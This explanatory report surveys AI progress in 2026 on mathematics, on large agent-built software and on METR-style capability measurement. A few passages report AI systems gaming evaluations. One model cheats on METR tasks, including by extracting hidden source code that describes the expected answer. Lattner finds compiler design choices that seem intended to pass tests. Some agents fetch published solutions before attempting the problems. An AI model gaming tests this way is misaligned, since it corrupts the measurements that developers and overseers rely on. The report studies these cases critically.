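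The people who checked the proof also wrote the paper, and several of them, including Sellke, work for OpenAI. But they published the full proof and the main conversation, so outsiders can check the mathematics and see who contributed what. There is also fairly good evidence that the proof is new, because people had discussed the problem in public and the search that found ten old solutions to other problems found none for this one.

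### What a computer-checked proof guarantees

A theorem in Lean has two parts, a statement and a proof. Here is a very simple one:

```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ) (ha : 2 ∣ a) (hb : 2 ∣ b) : 2 ∣ a + b :=
  dvd_add ha hb
```

The first line is the statement that if 2 divides two natural numbers a and b, then 2 divides their sum. The second line is the proof, which applies a library theorem called `dvd_add` to the two assumptions, `ha` and `hb`. A small program called the kernel checks that the theorem fits these assumptions and gives exactly this conclusion. If `hb` were missing, the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel also checks the library theorem's own proof in the same way, and so on down to a few basic axioms.

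People translating a long proof often begin with a blueprint, which lists all the intermediate statements and shows how they depend on one another. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes one for the prime number theorem, which is about how primes become rarer among larger numbers. Volunteers with a few free hours could each prove one statement from the blueprint.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the axioms, whether a person or a model wrote the proof, unless the kernel has a bug. AInauten's *AI Used to Verify Toughest Mathematics Proof Yet* mentions a demonstration in which a bug in a checker allowed a false, AI-generated proof to pass. Running several independently written checkers makes this much less likely.

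The kernel does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates problem 848 into Lean but writes that ab + 1 must be divisible by the square of every prime, instead of some prime. No number meets that condition, so only the empty set qualifies. The claim that no such set has more members than 7, 32, 57 and so on is then trivially true, and Lean would accept a proof of this useless theorem.

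Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tried to catch such mistakes in a collection of 200 research problems with Lean statements. They ran Lean's automatic proof tools on every statement, because an immediate proof would suggest a mistranslation, and found none. AI agents then reviewed each statement twice, once to compare it with the original problem and once to look for flaws in the Lean code. These checks don't establish that a solution is new, and Yao and colleagues had to remove one problem from an earlier version after finding its answer in the literature.

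### How far 2026 overtook the debate

Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote in OpenAI's November 2025 collection that no language model had yet made a decisive contribution to his research. In 2026 he said that AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

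Models have now solved many Erdős problems that were still open. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (The Brief, 2026) reports that one agent, which checks its work in Lean, solved nine. Yao and colleagues collected 110 research problems that people or AI systems solved in 2026, 40 of them from Bloom's site. For 55 of these, the published solutions credit an AI system with the key mathematics. The share rose from 14 of 34 in the first half of the year to 41 of 76 between July and September.

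Some of the new results are easy to check. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) lists a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 found to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that move every point of a space. According to the conjecture, if a determinant calculated from the formulas' derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, other polynomials can undo the move. To check the counterexample, a reader only has to calculate the determinant and confirm that two different points end up in the same place.

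Models also find answers in print. Yao and colleagues gave seven agents 40 of the solved problems and asked for Lean proofs. No agent solved more than seven problems without internet access, while the best solved 27 with it. The agents with access nearly always fetched the published solution first. A correct proof from such an agent is weak evidence of discovery unless someone checks the log to see whether it looked up the solution.

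The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October 2026, including three it withdrew, cover 372 problems. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), the model fully solved 63% of these and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had tried it on about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded or made progress on roughly 9%. It usually worked from a single prompt and used about three hours of ordinary computing per result. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten.

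### The Riemann hypothesis

The most important result of the year concerns the zeta function, which Bernhard Riemann used in 1859 to study how prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers as inputs, and its zeros are the inputs for which it equals 0. Some zeros are at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of ½. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a smooth estimate.

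In August 2026, Anthropic announced that a Claude model had raised the proven share of zeros that satisfy the Riemann hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the statement that the real parts of all the zeros are below a fixed number less than 1. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis he had developed with Claude.

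According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The work took about six weeks. The proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

Nobody could read all of that, but computers could check it. Two organisations, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, endorsed the proof the next day. *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that the checkers compiled every file, ran several independent checking programs, and confirmed that the proof used no extra assumptions and that its formal statement matches Riemann's hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described a version of it for Mathlib in *Formalizing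 zeta and L-functions in Lean*, well before there was a proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

The theorem is certainly new, since mathematicians would hardly have overlooked an earlier proof of their most famous open problem. That does not mean its ideas are new. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combined many ideas that people had already toyed with, but that the proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance.

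Finding out will take time because Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof. He tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### Is solving problems the goal?

Twenty-five Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. They warn about proofs that nobody understands. They accept that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields, but argue that AI companies harm mathematics by using its famous problems as a benchmark. The full text is in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*.

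The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sign that somebody had found new methods, which other mathematicians then studied, discussed and simplified. Students also learn by working on hard problems. A rapid supply of finished proofs could cut this process short. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports one signatory, Hugo Duminil-Copin, as saying that being dropped on the summit of Everest is very different from climbing it. More than 7,000 people signed within a week.

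Gowers agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026), he objects that many mathematicians, himself included, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a means to that end. He has contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but the company has never paid him. His own example supports the medallists on another point. At about 11, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but he discovered a pattern in the differences between successive powers that helped him years later.

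In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, defends AI mathematics. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Groups of mathematicians, he says, could study an AI proof in the same way.

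OpenAI said it had consulted mathematicians about how to publish its October results, and that it hoped the results would lead to further discoveries. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) points out that the company's advisers had opened their first statement by saying that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. It also complains that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) compares this complaint to Hardy asking Ramanujan who had wanted all his strange new identities. Aaronson knows of no immediate practical use for the October results, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them would find many uses, some practical.

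Aaronson's argument is a good reason to publish the proofs, but it depends on people understanding them, which is the medallists' main concern. Nguyen's comparison with the classification of finite simple groups has a similar weakness. No individual can absorb the whole classification, but human authors wrote and understood each part, whereas people may not yet have read parts of the Riemann proof. Researchers are now trying to turn its 17 million lines into explanations short enough for specialists to follow.

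## Can models write large programs that work?

A large program can fail in ways that a short one cannot, because its parts have to work together and a change to one can break another. In 2025 AI companies began to report that agents could keep working on such programs for a day or more, but they published little that outsiders could run. In early 2026 Anthropic and Cursor, which makes a code editor, released the full code of two large programs that agents had written, a C compiler and a web browser, which outsiders then tested.

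### The 30-hour run

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, the company devoted one sentence to long runs, saying it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks". A customer quoted on the same page also mentions 30 hours of autonomous coding.

Most of the details come from journalists. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 in latest bid for AI agents* (Field) reports that the model spent 30 hours writing a chat app similar to Slack, with about 11,000 lines of code, and stopped only when it had finished. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it says can build software* (Nolan, 2025) says that Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4 could work alone for only seven hours. In TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches Claude Sonnet 4.5, its best AI model for coding*, Anthropic researcher David Hershey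 described runs of up to 30 hours in trials with business customers. He said the model also set up databases, bought domain names and carried out a SOC 2 audit, a type of security review. Only an independent accounting firm can issue a formal SOC 2 report, so the model can at most have done an informal version.

Outsiders could inspect almost none of this work. Edwards (2025) noted in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours* that the company gave no specific details about the tasks. The announcement includes no code, prompts or logs, so readers could not run the chat app, see how often a person stepped in, or learn how many other attempts failed.

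The 30-hour figure is also hard to interpret because it measures how long the model ran, not how long a programmer would have needed, and a model that gets stuck runs for longer. Writing 11,000 lines in 30 hours is about six lines a minute, which is slow for a language model, so it probably spent most of the time testing and rewriting. Staying on task for that long was still progress. Edwards explains that earlier agents tended to lose track as errors accumulated and their context window (the text a model can take into account at once) filled up.

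### What a compiler does

The C compiler is much better documented. Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how agents wrote it for him at Anthropic, which published the code with its full history in February 2026.

A processor can carry out only very simple instructions, such as adding two numbers held in registers, the few storage slots inside the processor. A compiler translates a human-readable program into such instructions. *CCC vs GCC* (2026) divides the process into four stages. A preprocessor inserts the files that the program refers to. The compiler proper translates the result into assembly language, a readable list of instructions. An assembler turns this list into binary code, and a linker joins the pieces of code into a program that can run.

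Here is a C function that adds two whole numbers:

```
int add_numbers(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
```

GCC, a free compiler that programmers have been improving since 1987, can translate it into two instructions:

```
leal (%rdi,%rsi), %eax
ret
```

The first instruction adds the numbers in two registers and puts the sum in a third, and the second returns to the code that called the function. Claude's compiler instead copies both numbers from the registers to memory and loads them back before adding them, which gives the same answer but makes the program slower.

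### How 16 agents shared the work

Carlini asked 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler in the programming language Rust that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The basic scaffold was a loop of a few lines that started a new session whenever an agent finished one. Each session began with no memory of the previous ones, so the agents kept notes on their progress and on failed approaches.

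The agents shared their code through Git, a standard tool for combining programmers' changes. An agent claimed a task, such as handling "if" statements, by adding a text file named after it to a shared folder. If another agent tried to claim the same task, Git forced it to pick a different one. When the first agent finished, it merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted the text file. No agent was in charge, and most took the next obvious problem. Carlini gave a few agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

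The agents wrote a compiler of about 100,000 lines in nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000. They generated 140 million tokens, or 1,400 for each line of the finished compiler, so most of their output must have gone into reasoning, tests and code they later replaced.

Carlini reports that the compiler passes 99% of the GCC torture tests, a collection of awkward C programs. It can build a version of Linux 6.9 that boots on x86, ARM and RISC-V processors. It can also compile the database PostgreSQL, the video software FFmpeg and the game Doom.

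He had given the same project to earlier Claude 4 models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was the first to write one that passed large test suites, but its compiler could not compile any large real project. By Anthropic's account, its best model of 2025 could not do what Opus 4.6 did a few months later.

### Using GCC to find bugs

While the agents worked through test suites, each could take a different failing test. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because it is a single program. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

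Carlini solved this using GCC, which he could trust to compile the kernel correctly. Files compiled by different compilers can work together in one program, so he wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler.

Suppose a kernel has 16 files and the new compiler makes a mistake in file 10. The search might go like this:

1. The new compiler translates files 3, 7, 10 and 14, and GCC translates the other 12. The kernel crashes, so the mistake is in one of the four.
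2. GCC takes over files 3 and 7. The kernel still crashes, so the mistake is in file 10 or file 14.
3. GCC takes over file 10 as well. The kernel now boots, so the mistake is in file 10.

The agent can then study one file instead of the whole kernel, while other agents start from different random selections and find different bugs. Each step halves the number of files that could be at fault, so finding one faulty file among 2,844 would take about 12 steps. Some failures occurred only when the new compiler had translated both files in a particular pair, and finding these pairs took an extra search.

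### The limits Carlini reported

An x86 computer starts up in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux allows only 32 kilobytes of code for this stage. Claude's compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes, so it calls GCC to compile this code. It does not need GCC on ARM or RISC-V.

The agents had started to write an assembler and a linker, but these still had bugs, and Carlini used GCC's in his demonstration video. The compiler also failed on some projects, and even with every optimisation turned on, the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produced with optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and bug fixes often broke things that had worked.

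### What outsiders found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "Hello world", the simple example in its instructions. On new installations of two popular versions of Linux, the preprocessor did not look in the right folders for two standard files.

*CCC vs GCC* tried to build the Linux kernel with Claude's compiler. The compiler translated all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,784 errors because some of the information that connects the files was wrong. This result may be consistent with Carlini's claim that the kernel boots, because his demonstration used GCC's assembler and linker, whereas the outside test seems to have used Claude's assembler for the C files.

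The tester also compiled SQLite, a widely used database program, and ran 42 database operations. The results were correct, but the operations took 2 hours and 6 minutes, 737 times as long as the 10.3 seconds taken by the version GCC compiled without optimisation. A single query, which looks for rows in one table whose values do not appear in another, accounted for about 98% of the time. It took 7,432 seconds, compared with 0.047 seconds for GCC's version.

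*CCC vs GCC* attributes this gap to slow use of memory, compounded over about a billion steps. But if each step takes ten times as long, the whole run also takes ten times as long, not 158,000 times. GCC's version could not have done a billion steps in 0.047 seconds, so it must have used a shortcut. Claude's version may have missed the shortcut because of an undiscovered compiler bug. On the other 41 operations combined, Claude's version was roughly ten times slower than GCC's.

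Another test, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (2026), covered individual features of C. Valid programs compiled with Claude's compiler gave the right answers, including in difficult cases of decimal arithmetic. The test also included six programs with deliberate mistakes. GCC reported all six, but Claude's compiler reported only two. It silently accepted a program that stored the word "hello" in a variable meant for a whole number, and another that gave three inputs to a function that takes two. A programmer using it would have to find such mistakes when the program ran.

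The most thorough outside test is by Regehr (2026), whose research group developed Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random C programs to expose compiler bugs. YARPGen computes what each program should print. With Csmith, the tester compiles the same program in two ways and compares the results. In an earlier, smaller test with these tools, Claude's compiler mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

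Many of the bugs involved confusing signed and unsigned numbers. The same 32 bits represent 3,000,000,000 as an unsigned number and −1,294,967,296 as a signed one. A compiler that confuses the two can therefore produce a program that runs normally but gives a badly wrong answer.

Regehr reduced each failing program to a few lines and asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to fix the compiler. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 tests with each tool and found no more mistranslations. The repaired compiler therefore very probably mistranslates fewer than 1 in 60,000 programs of these kinds. But the tools use only part of the C language, and he expects more bugs in the rest. He also considers the 11 bugs basic and does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

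His result is relevant to a criticism by Chris Lattner, who created the compiler system LLVM. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) reviewed the code and found that several design choices seemed intended to pass tests rather than solve the general problem. He predicted that the compiler would not work well beyond its test suite. The original bugs support his prediction. But 11 fixes would probably not have been enough to make the compiler handle hundreds of thousands of new programs if the agents had fitted its design closely to the tests.

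### Training data and human help

Critics also objected that the agents had learned from existing compilers. InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* quotes one who said they had trained "on the same code they were asked to reproduce". Lattner agrees that the training data clearly included GCC and LLVM, and thinks Claude in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He doesn't consider this cheating, because he learned from GCC too when he built a compiler, but he sees nothing novel in the result.

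Carlini calls the project a "clean-room implementation" because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the developers have not seen the original code, so it does not fit a model that was trained on that code.

The objection is a good reason not to call the compiler an invention, and to expect less from the same agents on unfamiliar kinds of software, but it doesn't explain the whole result. GCC and LLVM were public long before Anthropic trained its first model, so earlier Claude models had presumably seen them too. Those models failed at the same project, so remembering how compilers work was not enough to make 100,000 lines of code work together.

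A second objection is that people did much of the work. Carlini wrote none of the compiler's code, but he says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found test suites, devised the method for isolating kernel bugs, and added automatic checks when the agents began to break existing features. He also had to design the tests around the model's weaknesses. For example, Claude would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run only a random 1% or 10% of them.

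The $20,000 does not include his time or the decades of work behind GCC and its tests. The project's dependence on GCC and its tests is the more serious problem for anyone who hopes to repeat it with other software, because a new kind of program usually has no trusted version to compare it with. Somebody also has to decide what the program should do before an agent can test it.

### A browser from scratch

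Cursor tried a larger project in January 2026. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents worked on a web browser for nearly a week and wrote over a million lines of code.

Cursor first tried systems like Carlini's, in which equal agents claimed tasks in a shared file. The agents often held tasks too long, so 20 of them did only as much work as two or three. Sharing the file more flexibly helped, but the agents still avoided difficult problems and made small, safe changes. Lin then divided them into planners, which studied the code and created tasks, and workers, which each completed one task at a time. After each cycle, another agent judged whether to continue.

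Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, announced "We built a browser", according to Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*. He said it had three million lines of code.

Two days after Lin's post, the developer embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that compiling the browser's code produced 34 errors. The developer could not find a version that compiled cleanly among the last 100 changes. Lin's post had included a video but no instructions for building the browser.

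Cursor soon added instructions and fixed the build. On 19 January, Willison (2026) followed the instructions and got a working browser window, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Google's home page looked mostly right, apart from badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. His own website was readable but had misplaced quotation marks. He took these faults as evidence that the agents had not simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

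In an interview for *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, making thousands of changes an hour. He let them introduce small errors because checking that every change compiled would have slowed them all down. He said the agents usually fixed these errors within a few changes, so the number of errors stayed stable.

This partly explains why the developer found no working version. At thousands of changes an hour, 100 changes can cover just a few minutes, and with so many agents at work there may always be an error somewhere. But a browser that doesn't compile is useless, however quickly the agents fix each error, so someone has to stop the process and repair the remaining errors, as Cursor did.

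The browser was also less complete, and less "from scratch", than the announcement suggested. It could show Wikipedia and CNN slowly, but an agent had switched off JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, because that part was unfinished. The agents also used existing libraries to draw graphics and arrange text. Lin thought they should perhaps have written their own replacement for one library, Taffy, which calculates the layout of parts of a page, but he had never told them which libraries they could use. He said Cursor wanted to study how large groups of agents work and never meant people to use the browser.

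### Large proofs in Lean

Later in 2026, teams of agents wrote very large amounts of code in Lean, a language in which a computer checks the whole result instead of testing a sample of cases. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher.

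In October, the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. A group describes the symmetries of an object, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, somewhat as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists all of them, in several infinite families and 26 exceptions. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, translated it into a form a computer can check in 24 days.

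Lean suits this kind of teamwork because different agents can prove different intermediate statements. They can't get a false step accepted by fitting it to the tests, as they might when writing a compiler, and nobody has to write thousands of test cases.

People still have to check that the final statement is the right one. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. It takes more work for the classification of finite simple groups, because the statement depends on definitions of all the families and exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements, so people have to define it indirectly.

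The objection about training data applies here too. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, and the agents had to turn the published arguments into code. They could not just copy the text, because a published proof often leaves out steps that its readers can fill in, and it may contain errors. Axiom Math's agents exposed errors in the published proof of the classification, most of them minor.

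## What do controlled measurements say about AI coding?

Teams of agents built the C compiler and the browser, with an engineer designing the tests or the scaffold. These two projects don't show how often an agent finishes an ordinary programming task, or whether programmers get more done with AI. To measure that, researchers have given many models the same timed tasks and compared the output of programmers with and without AI.

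### The time horizon

METR's 50% time horizon is the usual measure of how long a task agents can complete, based on the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing CUDA kernels to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

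METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program graded the results. The researchers then fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If a task is exactly as long as the model's horizon, the two logarithms cancel, and the probability of success is σ(0) = 50%.

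With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t). A model with a 60-minute horizon has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 20% chance with a four-hour task and an 11% chance with an eight-hour one. Real models behave similarly. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, compared with four times shorter in this example.

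According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's running time is different from its time horizon, so Claude Sonnet 4.5's 30-hour run is compatible with METR's original estimate of about two hours for its horizon.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

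### From one hour to a working week

In January 2026 METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of recent models with a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
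| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

So the best horizon grew about fivefold in nine months. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, so its current figures differ somewhat. Claude Opus 4.6, which wrote the C compiler, has a horizon of about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026).

By then METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In a progress report for February, it called even the larger set "nearly saturated", and in May it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It therefore added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks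 that take a person about a working week. The horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold each year.

### How much do the horizons mean?

The estimates for the best models depend on a small number of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the human times for the rest. Most of the human times in the November set are also estimates.

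To measure a horizon precisely, METR also needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the confidence interval for its horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. The newsletter quoted METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy."

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 12 hours might really be as short as 5 hours or as long as 28.

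Doublings of the time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating can affect the estimate even more. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. If METR counts these attempts as failures, as it normally does, the model's time horizon is 11.3 hours. It is 71 hours if METR discards them and over 270 hours if METR counts them as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

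Other critics doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls them contrived and objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR has published some evidence on both points. It found that models do worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback, but improve on them at a similar rate. It also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own code to fix the same problems, because the contractors had to learn how the code worked. A task that METR lists as one hour long might therefore take someone who knows the project between 3 and 12 minutes.

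Data from inside AI companies support the critics. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. By contrast, models with a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks had existed since February, and such models should complete well over half of METR's two-to-four-hour tasks.

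Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives tasks 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Familiarity with the code could explain much of this gap. If OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own experts work, METR's factor of 5 to 18 for familiarity would reduce the 33-fold difference to between twofold and sevenfold.

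The rest may be due to automatic grading, which excludes work that requires judgement. METR's November update includes a few such tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems for METR, whose staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR still rated designs by newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models of a year earlier.

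### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saves developers time, which a time horizon doesn't show. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided whether developers could use AI for each task, so they could compare each developer's tasks with and without it. When developers could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

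Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected it to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

The trial was small, with a confidence interval for the slowdown of 2% to 39%, and it covered an unusual group of developers who knew large, mature projects extremely well. But because of random assignment, the slowdown can't be explained by developers choosing to use AI on their harder tasks. The result also gives good reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

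METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported early results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a slowdown. METR considered these estimates unreliable. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. If those were the tasks where AI helped most, the trial underestimated its benefit. Timing the work had also become difficult because some developers were running several agents at once. METR thought AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but could not say by how much.

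### Twice as many changes

Counting what programmers produce avoids the problem of timing individual tasks. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before adding them to the main code. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. AI eventually wrote about 90% of the pull requests.

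Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also approved about twice as many changes without writing a comment.

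The steady reversal rate is some evidence that quality did not collapse, but a company can only reverse mistakes that somebody notices, and fewer people were looking for them. The study also had no control group. Developers told to double their output have a reason to split their work into smaller changes, which would raise the number of changes without producing more software.

### More code, fewer extra releases

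Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied whether the extra code reached users. They had data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, including when each used AI tools. They matched developers who started using a tool with similar developers who did not, and compared how their work changed.

The researchers measured developers' activity in commits, the individual changes saved to a project's history. Commits rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types, by 140% once developers also had agents that work alongside them, and by 180% once they also had agents that work alone. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026), which covered the May version of the paper, reports a 20% increase in releases and a 741% increase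 in lines of code. The researchers also examined four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links. Before a release, somebody has to decide what to build, review the code and fix what goes wrong, and AI had sped up these steps less than it had coding. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is 0 for left and right shoes, because an extra left shoe is useless on its own, and very large for two brands of the same shoe.

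A simple example shows how strongly an elasticity of 0.25 limits the gains. Suppose output depends equally on the amount of coding, C, and the amount of other human work, H. The standard formula with this elasticity is

output = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If C and H are both 1, output is 1. If C rises by 180%, to 2.8, and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited coding would raise it to just under 1.26. The equal weights are an assumption, but the result is close to the measured increase in releases.

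Because nobody assigned the tools at random, some of the measured effect may have other causes. A developer might start using an agent because a busy project is about to begin, and would have written more code even without the agent.

### How can all of these results be true?

An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict METR's trial. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) describes trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company in which randomly chosen developers received a tool that suggests code completions. They completed 26% more tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 46%.

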